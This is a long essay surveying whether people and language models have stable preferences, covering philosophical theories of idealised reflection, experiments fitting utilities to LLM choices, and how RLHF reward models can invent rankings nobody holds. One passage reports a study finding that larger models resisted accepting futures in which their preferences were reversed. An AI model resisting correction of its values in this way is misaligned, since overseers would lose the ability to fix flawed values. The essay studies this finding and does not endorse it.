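Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, looks for the right conditions for reflection in what people share. He builds on Adam Smith, who thought that we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes, then find that real spectators are often biased or misinformed. Because we want to deserve praise, not just receive it, we come to imagine an impartial and well-informed spectator. This gives the idealisation a source in ordinary life. But the theory concerns moral judgement, and it leaves room for variety. Smith thought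 that the politeness admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court. An impartial spectator of the most general kind would condemn slavery everywhere but could approve of both of the graduate's careers.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists judge policies by the preferences people would have if they made no errors, so it matters to them in practice whether reflection has a single end point. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out in detail Sugden's criticism that this approach assumes an inner rational agent and a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices.

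Students in an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler could leave with either a coffee mug or some money. Those who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who simply chose between the mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours is not a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

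Infante and colleagues accept that some purification is reasonable. If two suppliers sell the same energy, a customer who pays the higher price has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how the customer sees them. Infante and colleagues see no such ranking of mugs and money.

Their main argument compares Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but no limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge doesn't determine which is better, he will still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's errors might leave his choices as dependent on how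 the food is displayed as they were before.

A defender of purification could insist that rationality requires a preference between cake and fruit. If SuperReasoner adopted one only to meet that requirement, arbitrarily if necessary, his preference would not show that Joe had preferred either all along. Similarly, if the ideal graduate settles on law at a step where her reasons allowed either job, her preference is not evidence of what the actual graduate wanted on Monday.

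Some economists might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow and reflective part of the mind. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 probably evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and may mainly support it. If so, we have no reason to expect that System 2 could produce a full set of preferences by itself.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) defends a way of judging policies that does not assume people have true preferences. Bernheim thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. In his view, economists can correct people's judgements about means but not about ends. For example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes a yellow box because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but it contains pears, and the red box she turned down contains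 apples. An economist should ignore that choice because she was mistaken about the boxes, but should not try to correct her taste in fruit.

After setting such mistakes aside, Bernheim ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the lowest price someone would accept for an object is $3 or $5, depending on how the question is framed, and neither framing misleads her. Bernheim concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her and does not try to narrow the range.

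Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel withstands Sugden's criticism. That seems correct as far as the inner agent is concerned, because Bernheim allows well-informed choices to conflict. However, his framework may give little guidance on hard choices. If the graduate would choose teaching after an honest talk with a teacher and law after an honest talk with a lawyer, Bernheim has to leave the two jobs unranked, which is the right result if her preferences have a gap.

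### Realism

The argument against a single end point also assumes that nothing outside the graduate's values determines which idealisation to use. Realists about value, such as Enoch, reject this. *Robust realism* (2026), a course handout, describes his view that some truths about what we ought to do do not depend on anyone's mind or responses. For him, reflection is like reading a watch, in that one way of doing it is better than another if it leads more reliably to the truth.

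One of Enoch's arguments is that we can't deliberate without assuming such truths. When the graduate lies awake over the two jobs, she seems to be looking for the right answer, and it would be odd for her to think that whatever she settled on would be right. This is a fair description of many decisions, but it shows at most that deliberation feels like a search for the right answer, and there may be no single right answer to find.

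Realism also doesn't guarantee that one career is better than the other. The two may be on a par, and then even a perfect reasoner would not find that one is better. Even if one is better, the graduate could know it and still prefer the other.

A different difficulty, which the philosopher Sharon Street raised in 2006, is that evolution shaped what people value by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce. If values are independent of us, as realists believe, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our attitudes to match them, and reflection that starts from badly mistaken attitudes may never correct those mistakes. Realists can reply that our ability to reason about value, like our ability to do mathematics, might have developed well beyond what survival required. In a related argument, quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Street imagines other communities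 that use "good" for something else, and says that there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to determine whose use is better.

### Constructivism

Street's own view is a form of constructivism, on which something is valuable for a person if that follows from the person's practical standpoint, meaning everything she already values or takes to be a reason. "Follows" means something like logical implication, given the facts, and not what she would come to think after a certain process. This avoids path dependence because what a set of commitments implies doesn't depend on the order in which anyone thinks about them. The graduate's commitments imply that a raise makes teaching better, whether or not she has noticed.

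A person's values may not imply that either teaching or law is the better job for her. On Street's constructivist view, there would then be no fact about which is better for her until her standpoint changed. Constructivism explains clearly how a person can be mistaken about her own values, but it gives no reason to expect a complete ranking of her options.

Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If she is right, reflection would lead everyone to the same answers on some moral questions, which would be important for a proposal like Yudkowsky's. It would not help the graduate, who can respect everyone's humanity in either job. Korsgaard also holds that people's reasons come from their practical identities, such as being a teacher or someone's daughter,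 and that people partly make themselves who they are by choosing. On that view, the graduate can't consult a finished self to learn which career to choose, because choosing a career is part of forming that self.

### Commitment

People who defer to an ideal self can end up too passive. Suppose the ideal graduate has all the relevant information and asks which job to prefer. Under the theory, she should prefer whichever job she would prefer with full information. This doesn't help her, because she already has that information. If her reasons don't favour either job, she will have to make up her mind. Yudkowsky partly recognised this when he doubted that one grand theory would settle what people should care about, and expected them to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

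Ruth Chang's account of commitment explains how someone could make up her mind in such a case without picking at random. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options, from reasons that a person creates by an act of will. Given reasons come first, so the graduate can't give herself most reason to take a plainly worse job by committing to it. But when the given reasons leave the options on a par, she can commit to one of them. She might commit to the children at the school, and their needs would then give her more reason to teach than they did before.

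The commitment is supposed to create this reason on the first day, before any pupils depend on her. Many philosophers think this makes reasons too easy to create. If the graduate can create a reason by an act of will, it seems she could cancel it by another, and a reason she can cancel whenever she likes does little to hold her to teaching. Joseph Raz also thinks she can choose either career by an act of will, but he denies that coming to want one gives her a new reason.

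This dispute is hard to settle because both views allow the graduate to fill the gap in her preferences either way. They differ over whether she would be making a mistake if she changed her mind on the second day, when nothing else had changed. Chang can say she would be ignoring a reason, while Raz would have to point to some disadvantage of changing plans.

If Chang is right, idealisation fails for another reason in cases of parity. An ideal version of the graduate might commit to law, and would then have more reason to practise it. But her commitment created that reason, and the actual graduate has made no such commitment, so the reason doesn't apply to her. The actual graduate could learn a great deal from her ideal self about what the two careers are like and still have no reason to copy the choice.

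### Judgements that survive counter-arguments

Nobody can observe an ideal self or check what it would prefer. Olivier Cailloux and Yves Meinard proposed something more testable in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2020). They begin with a person who has asked for help with a decision, the claims she might accept about it, and the arguments that bear on those claims. Roughly, a claim t belongs to her deliberated judgement if and only if

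some argument s supports t, and no argument s′ would defeat s in her eyes, from any perspective she might take.

A perspective here includes the graduate's mood and which arguments she has already heard. Suppose her argument that teaching is better than law is that her summer job was dull. If she has just been thinking about her debts, she takes them to defeat that argument, so it does not make the claim part of her deliberated judgement. The opposite claim, based on her debts, fails for the same reason. The claim that teaching with a raise is better than teaching without one survives from every perspective. So the definition does not require reflection to have a single end point, but it leaves a gap in her deliberated judgement where the order of the arguments matters.

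If an adviser says that the graduate would stand by a certain claim, other people can try to refute that prediction. They can look for counter-arguments, present them to her in different orders and ask her again a month later. If she accepts a counter-argument and the adviser has no reply that satisfies her, the prediction was wrong. Like most scientific hypotheses, the prediction can never be fully confirmed, since somebody may think of a new argument. This test is more demanding than most of the revision experiments, in which people read one or two arguments at most.

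The definition relies on what the person herself finds convincing. The recruiter who hides how many junior lawyers quit could give her an argument for law that she can't answer. Somebody who knew the figures could defeat it, so by the definition the argument never supported a deliberated judgement. In practice, though, she might not meet that person before she signs. Even if a claim survives every test, she may have first accepted it during the tests, so the method can identify what she would stand by without showing that she held it beforehand.

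## Whether language models have preferences to read off

A person who answers a series of questions remembers the earlier ones and may try to keep her answers consistent. A language model can't do this if each question comes in a separate conversation, because nothing carries over. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions this way and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. If they do, the model can't just be sticking to an arbitrary first answer, as people did when they priced unpleasant noises.

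In this research, a preference usually means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. Such a tendency doesn't require an attitude of favouring something, and the definition leaves aside whether models have experiences.

As with people, if a model's answers change with the wording, order or format of the questions, this suggests that it forms its preferences in context. Steady answers are consistent with a stored ranking, but a model could also produce them by working out each comparison from more basic tendencies each time.

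### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeated answers to measure how often the model chose each outcome.

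They then fitted a utility function that allows for variation. The utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are equal, the model should pick each outcome half the time. If the mean for x is higher by 1 and both variances are 1, it should pick x about 76% of the time.

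In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately and circular choices were rarer. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly picked outcomes formed a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

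Their most direct evidence that models store something comes from linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's processing of that outcome alone. As models got larger, these estimates came to account for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Comparison can't have created this information, since the model had nothing to compare the outcome with. However, a probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the choice, such as how pleasant most people would find the event.

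Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, hypothesises that training on internet text encodes human values in a model as directions in its internal space, and that written principles in the prompt select which directions affect a judgement. A model's ranking would then be partly stored and partly made in context, with the stored values allowing many rankings and the prompt determining which one the model gives. This is close to the view that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Young develops the hypothesis in a simplified mathematical model, so it still needs testing on the internal representations of real language models.

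### How a forced choice can produce a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format was responsible. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two scales. The four-point scale had no midpoint, so every answer had to favour one country, and a hierarchy of countries appeared again. The five-point scale had "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

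Suppose a model has no preference between saving a life in country X and saving one in country Y, but picks X 56% of the time when it has to choose. The cause might be trivial, such as how often each name appears near certain words in its training text. With both variances set at 1, the formula turns this into a difference in utility of about 0.2. The formula can't represent a gap in the model's preferences. An exact tie, a gap and a habit of always picking the first option would all come out as 50%, and any other percentage becomes a ranking. The same error can arise when an AI system learns from people who have to choose.

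An exchange rate between lives in two countries can make a model's slight lean towards one of them look enormous. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a·ln(N) + b, where a measures how much numbers matter and b differs between countries. Suppose a is the same for countries X and Y, and b is 0.2 higher for X. If saving ten lives instead of one adds only 0.2 to the utility, one life in X is worth ten in Y. If it adds 2, the same lean makes one life in X worth about 1.3 in Y. A rate of ten to one therefore means that nationality affected the model's answers as much as a tenfold difference in numbers did, but both effects could be small.

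We can't yet conclude that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A company would also want its model to answer "no preference" on this subject, so GPT-4o may have learned that answer as a rule. Offering a neutral option can therefore hide a ranking, although forcing a choice can also create one.

A further check uses the small-improvement argument. If "No preference" means that the model values ten lives in one country and ten in another equally, it should prefer eleven lives in either country to ten in the other. If it still answers "No preference", it may have a gap in its preferences, or it may be following a rule against comparing nationalities.

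Another remedy is to let models decline. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, includes "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like" in its list of tasks and fixes the rating of the opt-out option at zero. This separates tasks that a model picks over opting out from tasks that it picks only over worse ones. It doesn't reveal whether a model lacks a preference between two tasks that both rate above zero.

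### Changing the question

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions, varying only whether the options ran in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to answer with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. Reversing a list gives a model no reason to change its answer, so the result fits the view that models construct preferences in context.

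Other changes to the prompt supply something like a reason to choose differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested usefulness. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%. This increase could reflect a settled preference for better things on special occasions. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36%, and it is harder to see how the source of the money makes a product more worth having.

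Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, still found large effects of position in several of the 20 models they studied, which included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When two tasks were equally attractive, the most affected models would pick the one in a particular position at least 76% of the time.

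Effects like this are compatible with the orderly rankings Mazeika and colleagues found, because averaging over both orders of the options cancels them out. A model that always picks the first of two equally attractive tasks will seem indifferent between them on average, even though position decides each answer. The fitted ranking describes a tendency across many questions, so a single answer may go against it.

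In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs instead of rankings. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version has no penalty and instead gives the model free time for picking 2. Eight models played each of six versions 50 times at every level. A model that cares about both points and penalties should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and switch to a lower number once it is severe enough.

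Mikaelson and colleagues found a switching point within the range in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and version. Only 5 combinations met their full criteria for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. They take this as evidence that current models lack a unified preference structure.

The 26 combinations are weaker evidence than they seem. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 may be following instructions. A model that avoids 3 at every level may consider even the mildest penalty worse than losing a point. Neither model shows a trade-off, but either could have a complete ranking. Stronger evidence comes from the nearly half of combinations that had unstable transitions between choices as the severity rose, because this instability is hard to reconcile with any fixed ranking of points and penalties.

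### Whether measured preferences affect what models do

A ranking that appears only in a model's answers to comparison questions might be a product of those questions, so researchers have tested whether models' rankings also predict their behaviour elsewhere.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) asked five leading models about 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared every pair five times and, separately, ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alphabetical order could not explain the agreement, because it was unrelated to the models' preferences.

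This is a test of procedure invariance, and the models did far better than the Las Vegas gamblers who chose and priced bets. The models' test was easier, since picking from a pair and ranking a list are similar tasks. Still, the agreement fits well with the models having stored preferences, or at least basic tendencies that produce the same ranking each time.

The models' preferences also predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients that they ranked low. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But asking which charity deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers, so the advice may partly be a repeat of the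 same measurement.

Performance is a more independent test. Slama and colleagues gave the models thousands of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from the BoolQ test, and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, they detected no effect, although these experiments were too small to rule out a slight one.

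Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a sharper test. They fitted utilities to seven models' forced choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in the model's utilities. Other models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

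| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that this was not because the models had no room to improve, since an appeal for effort improved their work, or because they ignored the stated consequences, since harmful ones made their work worse. But their training had probably discouraged them from helping with those harmful causes, so they may have been reacting to the mention of a harmful cause rather than weighing one outcome against another.

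These results don't show that the fitted rankings were constructed in context. A careful translator may care a great deal about who gets the prize money and still translate equally well whoever gets it. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness could similarly keep a model's preferences from affecting its work. They also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations that affect comparisons and little else. Both explanations predict stable rankings with small effects on performance, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

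Models' choices in games also differ from what their answers predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of each game, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

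Wang and colleagues avoided the gap between answers and actions by making models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. With output length held fixed, most models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

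In another experiment, the 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. Their preferences were similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between any two models. Nearly all ranked the same group of questions highest. Wang and colleagues had written those questions to match what models produce when told to write anything they like, which is mostly contemplative prose about subjects such as memory and attention.

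These results are good evidence for stored tendencies, because the choices recur across thousands of separate trials and are similar in models from ten companies. Companies also have no obvious reason to train an aversion to tedious work. Wang and colleagues call the favourite questions "leisure", which claims more than the experiment shows. They built those questions from text that models already tend to write, so the free writing and the choices may both reflect a single tendency to produce that kind of text.

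### Values in ordinary conversations

Laboratory prompts are unlike most of what people ask. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of hundreds of thousands of real conversations, identified 3,307 values that Anthropic's model Claude stated or displayed in its answers. Some appeared across many contexts, while others depended on the subject.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, condensed these into 339 broader values and looked for them in 309,815 conversations about subjective matters. The sample covered three versions of Claude and 20 languages in equal shares. A statistical method then grouped values that tended to occur together, which produced four scales:

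- deference to the user or caution about harm
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour about uncertainty or a polished result

Anthropic found small but systematic differences between models and between languages in how Claude responded, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore come away with different impressions of how good it is.

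The differences between versions fit stored tendencies, because the versions handled similar requests and differed mainly in how Anthropic had trained them. The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Claude may form its priorities partly in response to the language, or training may have given it a stored habit of following each language's conventions, such as being warmer in Hindi. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation between conversations, and a Claude model assigned the labels, as the news site The Decoder pointed out. Finding a value in an answer is also not enough to establish a preference, because an answer can be both warm and rigorous without showing which the model would give up for the other.

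### Reasoning before answering

In most of these measurements, the model has to answer immediately. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum because they wanted to measure automatic responses, and Mazeika and colleagues allowed only a single-letter answer. If preferences form through reasoning, these methods record a model's starting point and miss the preferences it would reach by thinking further.

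Khan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of models' ratings with and without reasoning. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters so that each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Models then rated the letters, either immediately or after giving their reasons. Reasoning first reliably changed the average rating on three of the six cultural dimensions. The change was largest for letters that emphasised the long or the short term.

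So reasoning affected the answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether it improved them. Reasoning might have brought in considerations the models had missed, or it might have committed them to whatever they happened to write first. To find out, an experimenter would have to check whether repeated reasoning leads to the same ratings, and whether the models still give those ratings when presented with objections.

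*Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology* describes a related, informal experiment on two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen. In one condition, the model scored itself and explained the score. In another, it gave the score it would want itself to give, explained why, and wrote the reasoning it would want its future self to give. The experimenter then trained the model on those desired scores and reasons. Gemma's desired scores for altruism were lower than those in a control condition designed around helpfulness, and Qwen's were higher. So asking a model how it should answer can give a different result from asking it to answer. The experiment doesn't show which result better represents the model's preferences, and the same problem arises for people who have desires about their own desires.

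### Models that revise their own principles

Anthropic trains Claude using a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), that describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Some experimenters have gone further and let models rewrite such documents.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) had models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to be more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made it. Naam finds this encouraging, but it is ambiguous evidence about reflection because training already favours honesty and avoiding harm. The models may have reasoned their way to stricter rules, or merely produced more of what they had learned such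 documents should contain.

*Can AI Learn Its Own Rules?*, another LessWrong post, tests whether reflection converges by repeatedly revising a set of principles. It starts from a reconstruction of Anthropic's principles that satisfied none of 13 evaluators. In each of six rounds, the experimenters test the current principles on the same 25 scenarios, such as relationship advice and crises, and collect critiques from the evaluators. The hypothesis is that the principles will settle if they track real structure and keep shifting if they are only cultural conventions. But they could also settle because the same evaluators have no more objections. Evidence for a single end point would require different starting principles and different evaluators to lead to the same result.

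A model's approval of the outcome would not help much. Marginal Revolution's *Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?* (2026) argues that Claude probably had no standpoint of its own before training on the constitution, so its endorsement may show only that the training worked. Claude models have made the same point in tests. The graduate would be in a similar position after the law firm's month-long course. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in forced choices, larger models were less inclined to accept futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. A model that resists such changes would tend to endorse whatever values it already had, good or bad.

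Language models allow a test of openness that people don't, because an experimenter can start the same model a thousand times from the same state. Half the runs could consider the arguments for one option first, and the other half the arguments for the other. Every run would then reason at length and answer in several formats, with "I don't know" allowed. If nearly all the runs reached the same preference, training had probably fixed it. If they split according to which arguments came first, the experimenter should repeat the test with irrelevant text in place of the arguments. If the runs still split, the experiment would show only that the model was suggestible. If the split disappeared, that would suggest the model's starting values left the question open.

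## Learning values from people who have not settled them

A language model's starting values come partly from people who compared its responses during training. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to write more responses like the ones people picked. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that people have preferences to report. If people are undecided and pick a response only because they have to, the developers may teach the model a ranking that nobody held.

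### From comparisons to scores

Each item of training data consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers use these items to train a reward model, usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number for each response. Nobody supplies the right numbers. The reward model only has to find numbers that explain people's picks, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person picks a is

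P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options, which treats inconsistent answers as noise.

Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which means giving high probabilities to the choices people made. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes how developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, and train the system to earn higher scores. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparisons.

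The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these data are not ground truth, since two reasonable people may disagree and a person may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Both problems would arise even if everyone had a complete ranking, and gaps in a ranking cause a different problem.

### A ranking that nobody holds

Suppose 300 people share the graduate's preferences. They prefer teaching with the raise (T+) to teaching without it (T), and have a gap between law (L) and each teaching job. Each person answers one question, and 100 people answer each of the three comparisons. When the choice is between law and a teaching job, 50 pick law and 50 pick teaching. When it is between the two teaching jobs, 95 pick T+ and 5 pick T by mistake.

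| Comparison | What people picked | What the best-fitting model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| T+ or T | T+ 95% of the time | T+ 79% of the time |
| T+ or L | T+ 50% of the time | T+ 66% of the time |
| T or L | T 50% of the time | T 34% of the time |

We can check these predictions by counting wins. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model always gives each option as many expected wins as it really had. T+ won 145 of its 200 comparisons, L won 100 and T won 55. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set L's score at 0. By symmetry, T+ then scores some number a and T scores −a. T+ has the right number of wins if

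1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ) = 1.45,

which gives a ≈ 0.66. The model then expects T+ to win 66 comparisons with L and 79 with T, which makes 145.

So the model ranks T+ first, L second and T last, although none of the 300 people ranks law between the two teaching jobs. An assistant trained on these scores would recommend law to someone choosing between L and T, but teaching to someone choosing between L and T+, even though the raise left all 300 people undecided.

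A careful developer might notice the poor fit, since each prediction is 16 percentage points off. But if nobody had compared T+ with L, the model would have fitted the other answers perfectly. It would have scored T and L equally, put T+ about 2.9 above both, and predicted that 95% of people would choose T+ over L, when in fact only half would.

Offering the answer "I can't compare these" would reveal the gap. People with the graduate's preferences would give it for T against L and again for T+ against L, while people who thought T and L exactly equal would answer "equally good" and then choose T+ over L. Offering only "equally good" as a third answer would not be enough, because people with a gap might use it too, and a model that counts ties as half a win for each side would still produce the same ranking.

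*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to cover all four answers. The extended model gives each option several scores, and "incomparable" becomes more likely the more strongly some scores favor one option while others favor the other. For the graduate, the scores could be a job's value at the lowest and highest weights she might put on meaning. T+ scores higher than T on both, by 0.3 and 0.15. T scores 1.4 lower than L on one and 1.3 higher on the other. The model can therefore rank the teaching jobs without ranking either against law.

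This makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles the four answers sensibly can have a convex loss function. A convex function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so without one, training may stop short of the best fit. Their method also needs to know in advance how many scores to use. They say developers usually discard comparisons that people can't make. In this example, that would leave only the comparison between the two teaching jobs, and law's score would be arbitrary.

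The original percentages could also come from a divided group, half of whom firmly prefer teaching and half law. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of people requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise comparisons can't do it. The difference matters because a divided group might be best served by assistants with different settings, but no setting would match a preference that people don't have. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" also helps distinguish the two cases, because people with firm preferences would not need that option.

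### Asking the same people twice

Another check is whether people repeat their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this with two existing sets of ratings. In one, PRISM, a person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These attributions are rough, since they depend on judging which subjects people could have opinions about.

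In the other set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

These inconsistencies did not average out. The more consistent half of the raters judged content about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But a rater can be perfectly consistent without being right, for example by rating everything at 100 without thinking about it.

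A defender of the usual method could argue that someone who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which developers can train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently, but they object that the standard model can't distinguish such a person from one who has no opinion or is reacting to the wording. They also think many ordinary comparisons are sound, especially when one response is clearly better. The doubtful ones concern political neutrality, emotional support or harm, where developers most want to know what people value.

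### Telling values from mistakes

More data would help with some of these problems, but no amount would be enough to work out what the graduate values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is true even for an observer who knows everything she would do in every possible situation, including what she would say if asked.

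They call a person's complete pattern of behaviour her policy, π. It results from a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. So p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If the graduate signs with the law firm, her signature fits all of these accounts:

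- She values law and plans well.
- She values teaching but gives in to pressure.
- She values nothing and signs out of blind habit.
- She hates law and always does what she values least.

The last account generalises. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards. Pairing −p with −R reverses the signs twice and so produces the same policy as p with R. A person who perfectly pursues their values therefore behaves the same as a person with the opposite values who perfectly works against them.

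Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any account that yields the graduate's policy needs about as much information as the policy itself. The account on which she values whatever she does, and does what she values most, needs hardly any more. A realistic account is longer because it must also separate her values from her errors, and its perverse version is about the same length. Part of the argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language, but it should hold for any reasonable language.

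Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such accounts to physical theories that always make the same predictions. No data could separate those theories, and any of them would do for prediction, but the choice between accounts matters to someone who wants to help. An assistant that took the graduate to be perverse would predict her behaviour correctly but try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

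Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they can't get from behaviour alone. One might be that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they seem to share many such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. This would exclude the perverse account and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought.

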